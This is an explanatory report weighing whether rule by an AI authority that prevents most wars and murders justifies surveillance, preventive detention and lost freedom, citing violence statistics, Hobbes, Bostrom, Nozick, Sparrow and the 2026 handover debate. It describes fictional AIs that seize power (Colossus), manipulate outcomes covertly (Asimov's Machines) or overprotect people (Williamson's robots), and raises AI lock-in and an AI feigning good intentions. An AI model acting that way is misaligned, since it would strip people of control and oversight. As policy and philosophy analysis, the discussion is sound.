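# Rule by AI, fewer violent deaths and a lower quality of life: how to weigh the exchange

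## The proposed exchange and the deaths it would prevent

AI rule is government in which an artificial intelligence system makes and enforces binding decisions that people cannot readily overturn. No country has such a government, but philosophers, novelists and people who build AI have argued about it because a system strong enough to govern might also be strong enough to stop people killing one another. Its methods might leave the survivors with less freedom, more trauma or a lower quality of life. This report refers to accepting those harms in return for fewer deaths from war and murder as "the exchange". Whether anyone should accept it depends partly on facts, such as how many people die by violence now, and partly on how to compare a death prevented with a great many lives made somewhat worse.

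### One version of the bargain

Suppose an AI authority controls every army's weapons and every police force in the world. National governments still run schools and hospitals, but the authority never lets them launch a missile or move a tank. This prevents most wars. Murder is harder to prevent, because the authority has to know far more about ordinary people. Cameras and microphones cover the streets and the insides of homes. Software reads private messages for signs of a planned killing. Anyone who wants to travel to a town where a feud or a riot is under way needs a permit. The authority breaks up gangs and militias, along with any club or party that it judges likely to become one. When it predicts a high chance that someone will kill, it detains that person, sometimes for months, and the person cannot appeal to a court.

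Suppose also that all this works, and violent deaths fall by 90%. Violent deaths here are those in armed conflict or by homicide, including any killings by the authority itself. Most people never encounter an enforcement drone, but some encounter one at four in the morning and sleep badly for years afterwards. Nobody can vote the authority out, and some of the people it detains would never have hurt anyone.

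An authority that stayed out of private life would have little chance of foreseeing most killings within families, so cameras in the home seem to be more than a detail added to make the bargain unattractive. In 2024 partners or relatives committed almost 60 per cent of the killings of women and 11 per cent of the killings of men, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). Since men made up about 80 per cent of all victims, these killings accounted for roughly a fifth of the world's homicides.

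Detention without a conviction is even more common. The same UN report estimates that 11.6 million people were in prison worldwide in 2024, and that 3.6 million of them had not been sentenced. But states hold those people mostly on suspicion of something they have already done, while the authority in the scenario would hold people for what it expects them to do.

### Adviser, enforcer, ruler

Using AI against violence could bring about more or less of the scenario, depending on how much power the AI has. An AI that only advises has no power of its own. It might warn that a border dispute is about to turn into a war, draft the terms of a ceasefire or suggest which streets a police force should patrol, but people remain free to ignore it. If people lose any freedom, it is because human officials acted on the advice, and people can take the matter up with those officials. If officials never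 reject the advice, though, it becomes hard to tell from a command.

An enforcer of a few rules has binding power in a narrow field. It might hold the only keys to nuclear weapons, or stop any army from crossing a frontier, and leave taxes, speech, marriage and everything else to elected governments. How much it affects ordinary people depends on which rules it enforces. Most people would hardly notice a ban on invasion, which requires satellites and control over heavy weapons. But even a very short list of rules can be very intrusive if it includes a ban on murder, because enforcing that ban requires knowing what people do in their homes.

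A ruler both writes and enforces the rules, and it has authority over any part of life it chooses. The authority in the scenario is between an enforcer and a ruler, because it leaves the schools alone but decides for itself which political parties are dangerous. The exchange arises mainly with enforcers and rulers, since only they can take a freedom away and refuse to give it back. Both count as AI rule within the field they control.

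### How many people die by violence

The standard count of deaths in war comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research group in Sweden. It recorded around 244,600 people killed in organised violence in 2025 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026), up from 187,000 in 2024 (Bartlett, *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*, 2026). Since the end of the Cold War, only the genocide in Rwanda in 1994 and the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region in 2021 have produced higher tolls (Africanews, *Global conflicts hit record high in 2025, study finds*, 2026).

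UCDP sorts these deaths into three kinds. State-based conflict is fighting over government or territory, with a state on at least one side. Non-state conflict is fighting between organised groups that are not governments, such as drug cartels. One-sided violence is the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or an organised group. In each category, UCDP excludes violence that causes fewer than 25 deaths a year.

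The main source on murder is the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). Its *Intentional Homicide* (2026) defines intentional homicide as an unlawful death inflicted with intent to kill or seriously injure. The global rate in 2024 was 5.1 victims per 100,000 people, according to figures UNODC supplied to the UN Statistics Division. Multiplying that rate by a world population of roughly 8.2 billion, Our World in Data's (2023) figure for 2025, gives about 418,000 victims. CBS News reported UNODC's estimate that 83,000 women and girls died by homicide in 2024, and if they were a fifth of all victims, the total was about 415,000. UNODC's last full count was 458,000 victims in 2021, an unusually bad year.

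About 63.1 million people die each year from all causes, on the UN projections behind IndexMundi's *World Deaths Clock*. Set against that total, violence looks like this:

| Kind of killing | Deaths in the latest year | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| State-based conflict | about 153,000 (2025) | 0.24% |
| One-sided violence against civilians | about 76,500 (2025) | 0.12% |
| Non-state conflict | about 14,500 (2025) | 0.02% |
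| Intentional homicide | about 415,000 (2024) | 0.66% |
| Total, ignoring overlap | about 660,000 | about 1% |

About one death in a hundred is violent. Murder killed far more people than war did, even in one of the worst years for war in three decades. An authority that prevented nine-tenths of violent deaths would save close to 600,000 people a year. Violence kills about one person in 12,400 each year, so preventing one violent death would mean placing more than 12,000 people under the authority for a year. How great a loss that is depends on how much worse the year would be for each of them.

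The total of 660,000 is a little too high in one respect, because it counts some deaths twice. UNODC's definition of homicide includes gang killings and terrorist attacks, some of which UCDP also counts as non-state conflict or one-sided violence. Even if every death in those two UCDP categories were counted twice, the corrected total would be about 569,000, or 0.9 per cent of all deaths.

Larger errors, however, make the table understate how many lives ending wars would save. Pettersson (2026) explains in the *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* that UCDP's battle-related deaths include only direct deaths, not those of people who starve or fall ill because of a war. Pettersson thinks the true number of battle deaths is very unlikely to be below UCDP's best estimate and could exceed even its high estimate, because many events never reach the news. A yearly count also cannot include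 a disaster that has not happened yet, such as a nuclear war, and part of the appeal of an AI authority is that it might prevent one.

The homicide total depends on national records, and many countries keep poor ones or none. If a country has reported only once since 2000, UNODC applies that rate to every other year. If a country has never reported, UNODC uses the average for its region, except in Africa, where it sorts countries by level of insecurity. The estimate for sub-Saharan Africa, where homicide is common, is therefore among the least reliable.

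Different sources can even disagree about whether violence is falling. The UN human rights office documented 37,163 civilian deaths in armed conflict in 2025, 23 per cent fewer than the year before, while UCDP's figure for one-sided violence rose by more than 400 per cent. The UN office counts deaths it has been able to document, and it could not establish whether another 13,165 victims were civilians. The siege and massacres around the Sudanese city of El Fasher, which killed an estimated 60,000 people according to Africanews, dominate UCDP's total. Anyone who wanted to check an AI authority's claim to have reduced killing would first have to decide whose figures to use.

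The authority's own killings would be the hardest to detect. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports that existing governments killed almost 5,900 civilians in one-sided violence in 2025, under 8 per cent of all deaths in that category. Many of those killings took place in Tanzania after its election. But UCDP leaves out extrajudicial killings inside government facilities. UNODC's definition of homicide includes unlawful killings by police but excludes lawful executions, and the national figures come from the authorities themselves. A regime that killed people in its own detention centres and kept the records itself could therefore appear successful in both series. A fair statement of the exchange has to subtract the authority's victims from the lives it saves.

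### Where the deaths are

Violent death is very unevenly spread. Latin America and the Caribbean had 19.3 homicides per 100,000 people in 2024, or about one for every 5,200 people, and sub-Saharan Africa had an estimated 11.7 per 100,000. Together the two regions have slightly less than a quarter of the world's people but almost two-thirds of its homicide victims, according to the UN Statistics Division. The rate in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia was 0.9 per 100,000, or about one for every 111,000 people.

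War deaths are even more concentrated. Russia's war against Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, or 62 per cent of the world's battle-related deaths. Most of the dead were on the Russian side. That war and the killings around El Fasher together accounted for more than three-fifths of everyone UCDP counted that year. The fighting between Israel and Hamas killed another 14,400, as Bartlett reported.

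Homicide is also steadier over time than war. The number of homicides stayed between about 400,000 and 450,000 a year for most of the past two decades. Deaths in war vary much more, and Rustad notes that there were more battle-related deaths in the five years from 2021 to 2025 than in the previous twenty. Ending murder would therefore save roughly the same number of people every year, while ending war might save few people in one decade and a huge number in the next.

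Some people would gain much more from the exchange than others. If the authority watched everyone on earth in the same way, a resident of Tokyo would give up about as much privacy as a resident of Port-au-Prince but get a small fraction of the protection. Confining the harshest methods to the most violent places would prevent more deaths for each person subjected to them, but it would also mean treating some of the world's poorest people as suspects while leaving richer people alone.

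### What might get worse

Quality of life means how good a person's life is while it lasts. Researchers measure it in several ways that do not always agree. Some measure health. Others ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Others use an approach developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, and assess what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can move about freely, take part in politics and form friendships. A person living under the authority in the scenario could be healthy and report a satisfaction score of 8 but be unable to start a trade union, which would count as a loss only under the third approach.

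Well-being is the broader idea of how well a life goes for the person living it. Over a lifetime it depends on both quality and length, so the years that murder victims lose can be weighed against the harm a harsh government does to every year of everyone's life. Philosophers disagree about what well-being consists of, and the answer affects how much harm such a government does. If well-being consists of pleasant experience, a hidden microphone that nobody discovers does no harm. If it consists of getting what one wants, the microphone harms anyone who wants not to be overheard, even if they never find out. If some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, freedom may be one of them.

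Trauma is lasting psychological injury from violence, fear, detention or coercion, whoever inflicts it. A mother can suffer it when her son dies in a gang shooting or when he disappears into preventive detention, so rule by AI could both prevent trauma and cause it. The same is true of fear. According to the UN Statistics Division, about 66 per cent of people worldwide say they feel safe walking alone in their area after dark, but only 44 per cent do in Latin America and the Caribbean. Less violence could improve life even for people who would never have been killed. But fear is only loosely connected to violence. In Western Asia and Northern Africa, the region with most of the documented civilian deaths in war, 80 per cent say they feel safe.

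In everyday politics, freedom most often means non-interference, so people are free to the extent that others do not block or punish their choices. Murder and invasion are extreme forms of interference. An authority that stops them adds to freedom in this sense, but its permit requirements and detentions reduce it. A camera that only records does not block anything, although people who know it is there may start to restrict what they do. Some philosophers find this account of freedom too narrow and are concerned instead with domination, which is being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. Everyone in the scenario lives under domination, including people the authority has never interfered with.

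### Hobbes and the benevolent machines

The idea of submitting to a ruler in exchange for peace is much older than computers. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a common power to fear would live in a state of war, and that they are better off submitting to a sovereign who can keep the peace. Hobbes's sovereign was a person or an assembly. Three science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century imagined machines in that role, and each described a different drawback.

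In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), an inventor whose discoveries have led to a terrible war builds robots to serve people and guard them from harm. The robots take this instruction literally and stop people from driving, using tools and doing almost anything else in which someone might get hurt, until people have nothing left to do. The main character sees that the robots operate on the brains of unhappy people, so he ends by assuring them that he is happy. Nobody in the story dies by violence any more, and what people lose is almost entirely quality of life.

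Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is gentler. Four great Machines manage the world economy, and wars no longer happen. When small errors appear in the Machines' output, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that they are making them on purpose, to ease their opponents out of positions of influence. Hardly anyone is worse off in a way they would notice. But people no longer have any say in where humanity is going, though Calvin thinks they never had much.

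In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a sealed computer so that no human panic can start a war. The computer, Colossus, joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, and when the two governments cut the link between the machines, the machines fire missiles until it is restored. From then on Colossus keeps the peace by threatening mass killing, without the smothering kindness of Williamson's machines or the tact of Asimov's. It also watches its own designer day and night. Of the three authors' machines, only Colossus starts as an enforcer with a single task and makes itself a ruler.

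In the autumn of 2026, a public dispute broke out over handover, in which humans deliberately transfer control of society to AI rather than AI seizing it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that the blogger Scott Alexander defended the idea in October, arguing that AIs that reliably shared human aims might serve people's interests best if they were in charge. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, replied in November that the promised utopia looked more like a dystopia and asked where most of humanity had agreed to it. Within days, a post by the venture capitalist Bill Gurley had brought the argument to a much larger audience.

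## The case for accepting AI rule to end killing

Hardly anyone who defends AI rule thinks that freedom is worthless. Its defenders think that people need safety before they can make much use of freedom, and that human governments provide safety badly. The steps below come from several writers. None of them holds every step, but together the steps make a stronger case than any one of the writers does alone:

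1. Where no power can make everyone keep the peace, people kill out of fear as well as malice, because each has a reason to strike first.
2. It is therefore rational to give up a great deal of liberty to such a power, as long as everyone else does the same.
3. Human rulers die, use power for their own ends and enforce the law unevenly. An AI that shared human aims would have none of these faults.
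4. New technology may allow a few people to kill millions, or give a state good reason to attack first, and today's governments could not stop them.
5. How well people live under a government matters more than whether humans run it.
6. The dead have no freedom at all, so murder takes more from its victims than the authority would take from anyone else.
7. People should therefore accept AI rule once they have good evidence that the AI is safe, even if they would be less free under it.

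### Hobbes's bargain

In chapters 13 to 18 of *Leviathan*, published as the English civil wars were ending, Hobbes argues for submitting to a sovereign. He begins by observing that people are roughly equal in their power to kill. The weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of friends, so nobody is strong enough to be safe. People fight over possessions and reputation, but also because they distrust one another, and even people who mean no harm can do that. Suppose two farmers would both rather live quietly, but each thinks the other might attack, and whoever attacks first will probably win. Each then has a good reason to attack, and knows that the other does too.

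Hobbes counts as war any period when people know that others are ready to fight, even if no one is fighting. Nobody plants an orchard if someone else is likely to take the fruit. Life becomes "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Hobbes asks readers who find this too gloomy why they lock their doors at night when they have laws and officers to protect them.

Hobbes's solution is for everyone to give up the right to do whatever they think necessary for their own defence, on condition that others do so too. But it is dangerous to keep a promise to disarm if others might break theirs, and Hobbes concludes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". So everybody agrees with everybody else to obey a sovereign, a person or assembly with enough force to punish anyone who breaks the agreement. The sovereign promises nothing in return, so its subjects cannot accuse it of breaking faith,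 and they may not depose or punish it. It also decides which opinions they can publish. Hobbes admits that a sovereign may treat its subjects badly, but thinks even the worst treatment is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of a civil war.

Hobbes held that nobody can give up the right to resist someone who comes to kill, wound or imprison them. On this view, an AI authority may be entitled to send a drone to detain someone preventively, but that person has no duty to submit.

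A bigger difficulty with using Hobbes to support AI rule is that he compares having a government with having none, and most people already have one. Murder is already rare under the human governments of Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. Someone living there would be exchanging an ordinary state for a far more thorough one, so the horrors of life without government are the wrong baseline for measuring what that person would gain. Hobbes's argument is much stronger in a district that gangs control, or around El Fasher, where people have no effective protector.

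### What an AI sovereign would add

Hobbes worried in chapter 19 of Leviathan that when a sovereign died, a disputed succession would bring back the war that the sovereign had ended. An AI could spare people that danger because software does not age. But somebody usually decides when to replace software and with what, and under AI rule that decision would be worth fighting over, as a throne is. If nobody can replace the system, an AI with bad values might rule permanently, whereas death ended the rule of Stalin and Mao. Writers on AI call it lock-in when nobody can any longer change a regime or its values.

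An AI also has no children to enrich and no old rivals to humiliate, but the people who own or train it may have both. The AI could also have aims that its makers never intended, and control over people would be useful for a great many aims. In *Rule by AI*, the blogger Koenfucius (2026) asked the AI model Claude what an AI ruler would need. The answers included having no agenda of its own and being on humanity's side, with a warning that people can measure an AI's capability much more easily than its good faith. An AI's remarks about AI rulers are weak evidence, but the warning is sound, because an AI that meant well and one that only pretended to could give the same answers.

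Hobbes had another reason to trust kings, which was that a king's wealth and safety come from his subjects, so he ruins himself if he ruins them. This reason does not carry over to machines, because an AI ruler with automated factories and armed drones might not need people's taxes or military service.

Consistent enforcement is a better reason for preferring an AI. In Hobbes's account, people strike first because they cannot be sure that anything will restrain their neighbours. Human enforcement leaves some of this doubt in place, because police officers may take bribes and governments may protect their friends. A system that applied the same rule to everyone at all times would remove much of it. But the system would need stable aims, and even Bentham's Bulldog (2026), who argues for handover in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, concedes that current AIs lack consistent and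 stable preferences. A consistent system would also apply a bad rule everywhere, repeating the same wrongful arrests in every town.

### The urn of inventions

Hobbes compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, but he did not call for a sovereign over them. He thought this hostility did much less harm than lawlessness among individuals, because a king's army protects the work of his subjects. Anyone who wants a single authority over every state needs a reason to think this is no longer true.

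In a 2019 paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. Nuclear weapons happen to require materials that are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have made people forget the discovery.

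The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, or solve problems that require all states to cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could, even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

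Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which it could happen:

| Type of vulnerability | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's label |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Easy nukes |
| Type 2a | Powerful states are able to cause it and have an incentive to do so | Safe first strike |
| Type 2b | A great many people each do a little damage, and the damage adds up | Worse global warming |
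| Type 0 | A new technology has a hidden danger and causes it by accident | Surprising strangelets |

The strangelets in the last row are hypothetical particles that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same matter if an experiment produced them.

Bostrom considers stopping dangerous research and reducing the number of people who want to cause destruction, but doubts that either would be enough. Every country would have to give up the research for good, and if weapons were easy enough to make, a single remaining fanatic could use one. That leaves very effective preventive policing for the easy nukes and strong global governance for the first strike. As an example of such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who decides what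 to do. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of its output.

If the hypothesis is true, many more lives are at stake in the exchange. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of today's population would kill 1.23 billion people, as many as would die by violence in about 1,860 years at the present rate. An authority that removed a yearly risk of one in 1,860 of such a disaster would therefore save as many lives, on average, as one that ended all of today's wars and murders. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

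The paper does not call for an AI ruler, either. A human officer watches the feed from the freedom tag, and elected governments could in principle run the whole system. Bostrom also warns that surveillance and world government could themselves produce a catastrophe, such as a tyranny that nobody can remove, so he treats the vulnerability as a reason for them that other reasons might outweigh. His argument supports AI rule only if humans would be too slow to operate such a system, or too likely to abuse it.

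### The state as a service provider

In his October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover", Scott Alexander replies to people who think that humans must stay in charge whatever the results. He first distinguishes handover from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. According to Parekh, almost everyone who works on AI safety rejects successionism. Supporters of handover still put human interests first, and would give control only to aligned AIs, whose aims match those of humans.

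Alexander treats the state as a service provider. On this view, people need courts, roads and protection from murderers, and they should judge a government by how well it supplies them. People who chose an AI government because it did this better would have no more reason to feel conquered than a patient who chooses the better of two surgeons. If an AI could protect people better than any interior ministry, then insisting on human ministers would mean that some people died whom the AI would have saved.

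The comparison with a service provider has an important flaw, because customers can leave a bad provider, while AI rule is by definition government that people cannot readily overturn. A defender might answer that a single citizen cannot dismiss a human government either, and that few people can afford to emigrate. But voters together can dismiss a government, and the fear of dismissal gives it a reason to serve them well. An AI that nobody could remove would need another reason, and the only one available is that its makers gave it the right aims.

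Alexander describes five forms that handover might take. From the weakest to the strongest, they are:

1. Kemalist AI
2. President Claude
3. Parliament of Angels
4. Night Watchman
5. God

Most of the names come from familiar political arrangements. Kemalism is the doctrine of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. Turkey's army long saw itself as the guardian of that doctrine and removed elected governments that strayed too far from it. A Kemalist AI would leave ordinary politics to people and step in only when they broke the basic rules. Forethought, a research organisation, uses "President Claude" to mean elected AI representatives. The name "parliament of angels" suggests several benevolent AIs sharing power. In political theory, a night-watchman state protects people from force and fraud and does little else.

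The watchman comes after the president, even though a president has far more to do, because voters can replace a president. A watchman that prevented all killing would have to be stronger than any army that might want to remove it. Of the five, the watchman is closest to what Hobbes and Bostrom give people a reason to want.

The proposal called God goes much further. Teslo, who opposes handover, thinks it is the one Alexander favours. People would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The proposal depends entirely on being able to establish that the AI is aligned, and Teslo asks how anyone could do that. People would also hand over many decisions that have nothing to do with killing, so supporters of the proposal need to argue that an AI would make those decisions better too.

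### Handing off to reflective AI

Matthew Adelstein, who writes under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog, made that argument in an essay he wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He expects AIs to become better than people at making important decisions because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster. Human evolution was not directed at compassion, but developers can try to make an AI as compassionate as they like. Adelstein concedes that Claude is not yet coherent enough to be president, but says that if it were, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. Speed matters because some future threats may develop faster than any human can respond. One such threat is a larger version of Bostrom's danger, in which small groups become able to destroy entire civilisations.

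Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, wants these AIs to reason about ethics and change their values when they find good arguments, instead of preserving the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century. The essay compares three futures. In the best, AIs discover the correct moral theory and act on it. If no theory is correct, they could act on a compromise among the views people would hold after careful reflection, much as parties share power in a parliament. In the third, humans stay in charge and nobody follows a moral theory. Adelstein guesses that the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and the human-run world less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If so, keeping humans in charge would lose more than 99 per cent of the value of the best future.

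Those fractions are guesses, and they assume that AIs would use the resources of space to create enormous numbers of happy digital minds. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would arrive at very different numbers. It is also uncertain whether AIs will find the right moral answers. A sequel, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives odds of about 60 per cent that the world could in principle build AIs that do.

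Bentham's Bulldog gives three replies to the objection that handing control to AI would leave humans without a say. Citizens of a democracy already hand most decisions to representatives. Humans could keep control of nearby space and of the decisions they care about most. And on some views, a system of government is good because it makes good decisions, whoever takes part in them. The comparison with representatives has the same weakness as the comparison with service providers, because voters can take their power back at the next election.

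The essay sets conditions for handing power to AIs and does not propose doing so now. It calls for strong evidence that the AIs are not hiding other motives. They should also be very intelligent, skilled at moral philosophy and open to changing their values, with stable preferences and a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. Humans would then still make the biggest decisions for a period, but consult AIs about most of them.

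An AI ruler's openness to new values fits badly with Hobbes's reasons for wanting a sovereign. People who submit to a ruler for protection need to know that it will still protect them in thirty years. A ruler that revises its values might conclude, after careful thought, that some killings were justified, or that people's present quality of life mattered less than something else. Adelstein accepts a version of this. Humans would probably refuse to create a vast population whose lives were barely worth living, even if the correct moral theory called for it, and Adelstein treats that refusal as a reason to let AIs decide.

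### How many people hold this view

Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the big AI companies supports some version of handover, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. The estimate comes from conversations during Teslo's first weeks in San Francisco, and a proper survey might give a very different figure. The idea is extremely unpopular with the general public, according to *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026).

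Leaders of AI companies have begun to reject the "handoverism" label, which makes it hard to know what the companies think. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, denied in late November 2026 that he or the company supported handover. Williams finds the denial hard to reconcile with Amodei's own writing and with more explicit statements by others at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the denial is consistent with what Amodei has always said publicly.

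The estimate also combines people who welcome AI rule with people who are resigned to it. An employee of one of the big AI companies told Teslo that he didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but that he could see no other outcome once superintelligence arrived, and that it was much better than everybody dying. Mowshowitz opposes handover, but he thinks every alternative he has heard of is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. Someone who accepts AI rule to avoid extinction has not accepted it as a way to reduce murder. If people could avoid both superintelligence and extinction, many of these supporters might prefer to keep their present governments, even with the wars and murders those governments fail to prevent.

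### The dead have no freedom

One argument for the exchange, which doesn't depend on any prediction about superintelligence, is that anyone who values freedom ought to want people to stay alive. Murder ends a man's freedom to marry, change jobs and quarrel with his brother, all of which he could still do under surveillance. For someone who would otherwise be killed, even the harsh authority that watches homes and breaks up political parties leaves far more freedom than death does. Critics of AI rule who live in safe cities can easily forget this because they are unlikely to be killed.

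The usual reply is that the argument shows only that life is necessary for freedom, not that it is more important. People need food to have friends, but that does not make extra food more important than a friendship. Most people also do not act as though staying alive always comes first. They ride motorcycles, cross seas in small boats to escape dictators and join resistance movements they know may get them killed. If life mattered more than freedom simply because the dead cannot be free, a government would be right to forbid all of this, and Williamson's robots would have been right to take away the tools and the cars.

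This reply requires a defender of the exchange to compare amounts of freedom, but it does not put freedom above life. A murder victim loses all freedom, which is clearly more than the part any one survivor loses. But the authority rules more than 12,000 people for each death it prevents in a year, so even someone who cared only about total freedom would need to know how much each of those people loses.

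## The case for refusing AI rule even if it saves lives

Some people would refuse AI rule without first working out how much freedom each person loses for each life saved. They may accept that it would save lives but object to its power, its treatment of innocent people, the loss of any say in how their lives go, or the fact that nobody asked them. Fixing one of these faults would not fix the others. A gentle AI that never detained anyone would still have unchecked power, and an AI that everyone had voted for might still lock up innocent people.

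### A kind master

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke mocked the idea of submitting to an absolute ruler out of fear of one's neighbours. He compared it to avoiding polecats and foxes but thinking it safe to be eaten by lions. Locke's objection assumes that the ruler will harm his subjects. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow has made a version that applies even if the ruler is harmless.

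Sparrow's article "Friendly AI will still be our master" (2023) responds to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Many researchers who worry about superintelligent AI hope to make it friendly, so that it wants people to do well. Sparrow thinks a friendly AI would leave people in the position of a well-treated dog, whose comfort depends on its owner's goodwill.

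The argument relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as the absence of domination. For Pettit, a power to interfere dominates people only if it is arbitrary, meaning that the people subject to it have no control over it. A horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes is not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. Laws can restrict people without dominating them, as long as citizens can contest the laws and remove the government that made them.

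Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's reasoning roughly like this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligent AI would dominate them, because it could interfere in their choices and they could not control it.
4. They should therefore not want such an AI to exist.

Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want and then carries it out. This would be better than an AI that ignored them, but nobody could force it to continue. Citizens can eventually overthrow a government, but Sparrow doubts that they could overthrow a superintelligence, or that anyone could build one incapable of turning against people. He then applies Pettit's "eyeball test", by which citizens are free if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. People who knew that an AI could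 ruin them would try to please it. Under the authority that listens to homes and detains people without appeal, someone might watch what they said in the kitchen even if it had never detained anyone on their street.

Luck draws an analogy with flying. People board planes despite the risk of a crash because the best outcome, and the usual one, is that they arrive safely. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they could decide to stay at home without knowing how often planes crash. If Sparrow is right, rule by a friendly AI is like the hijacking, a bad outcome even if every effort to make the AI safe succeeds.

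Luck replies by applying the same argument to God. An all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove him. If a friendly AI would still dominate people, so would a good God. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, but many people hope that he does, including some who don't believe he does. Luck concludes that they should reject the first step of the argument. People should want what he calls optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while something could still stop them for the right reasons.

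To support this, Luck imagines that humanity grows decadent from using technologies an AI has given it and sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might become a rival. An AI that could never act against human interests would let this happen, whereas one that could dominate humanity would prevent it. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive children of care and intimacy that matter more to them than freedom from domination.

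The alien example shows that freedom from domination is not worth every sacrifice. But hoping that a perfectly good being exists is different from building a machine and trusting that it is perfectly good. Luck's God cannot want to do wrong, while an AI's goodness would depend on how well its makers had trained it. Parents also lose their power when their children grow up, and AI rule has no such end. Luck does not claim that humans are too immature to govern themselves, and he is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

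A stronger reply comes from Pettit's own theory, in which domination has degrees and private people can dominate as well as governments. A shopkeeper who pays protection money to a gang already lives at the mercy of unfriendly people. An AI authority that broke up the gang would give the shopkeeper a milder master. In Tokyo, where few people live in fear of a gang, it would mostly give people a master they did not have before. Sparrow's objection is therefore strongest where the authority would save the fewest lives. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, so he treats domination as a very serious harm but does not rule it out absolutely.

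### Detaining the innocent

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave a reason to refuse the authority's methods, whoever controls it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he distinguished between trying to minimise violations of rights and treating rights as constraints on what anyone may do, even to prevent other violations. His example is a mob that will go on a murderous rampage unless someone punishes an innocent man. The goal of minimising violations could justify punishing him, but treating his rights as a constraint rules it out.

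Suppose the authority detains ten people for a year, and nine of them would otherwise have committed a murder. Someone trying to minimise rights violations would probably approve, because nine murders are much worse than ten detentions. Nozick's constraint forbids detaining the tenth person, who would never have hurt anyone. It may also forbid detaining the other nine, since they haven't done anything yet. If the authority does nothing, the murderers will violate their victims' rights, but if it detains the tenth person, it will violate a right itself.

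Nozick's reason is that people have separate lives. A woman who has a painful operation to live longer benefits from it herself. When the tenth detainee loses a year so that strangers can live, only the strangers benefit. Nozick thought that talk of a gain for society as a whole hides this difference.

His position is more compatible with AI rule than it may appear, though. In a later chapter, Nozick allowed that the public might restrain dangerous people in advance if it compensated them for the disadvantages, but the authority in the scenario offers no such compensation. He also defended a night-watchman state, limited to protecting people's rights. An AI that only stopped tanks at borders might violate nobody's rights in Nozick's sense, although Sparrow would still object to its power.

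Nozick also saw that constraints can seem irrational, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler developed the point in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). People who care about rights should presumably want fewer violations of them. If murder is so terrible that nobody may commit it, nine murders ought to be worse than one wrongful detention, and it is strange to let the murders happen to avoid the detention.

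Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel, two other American philosophers, have answered that constraints give everyone a higher status. If it is permissible to sacrifice an innocent person to prevent greater wrongs, then everyone is a being whom others may sacrifice, even if it never happens to them. Shelly Kagan replied that people can also have a high status as beings whom others must save, and a rule that protects the tenth detainee lowers this second status for the nine murder victims. Because both sides can appeal to a status, status doesn't settle the matter. Nozick's point remains that the detainee would be harmed for someone else's benefit.

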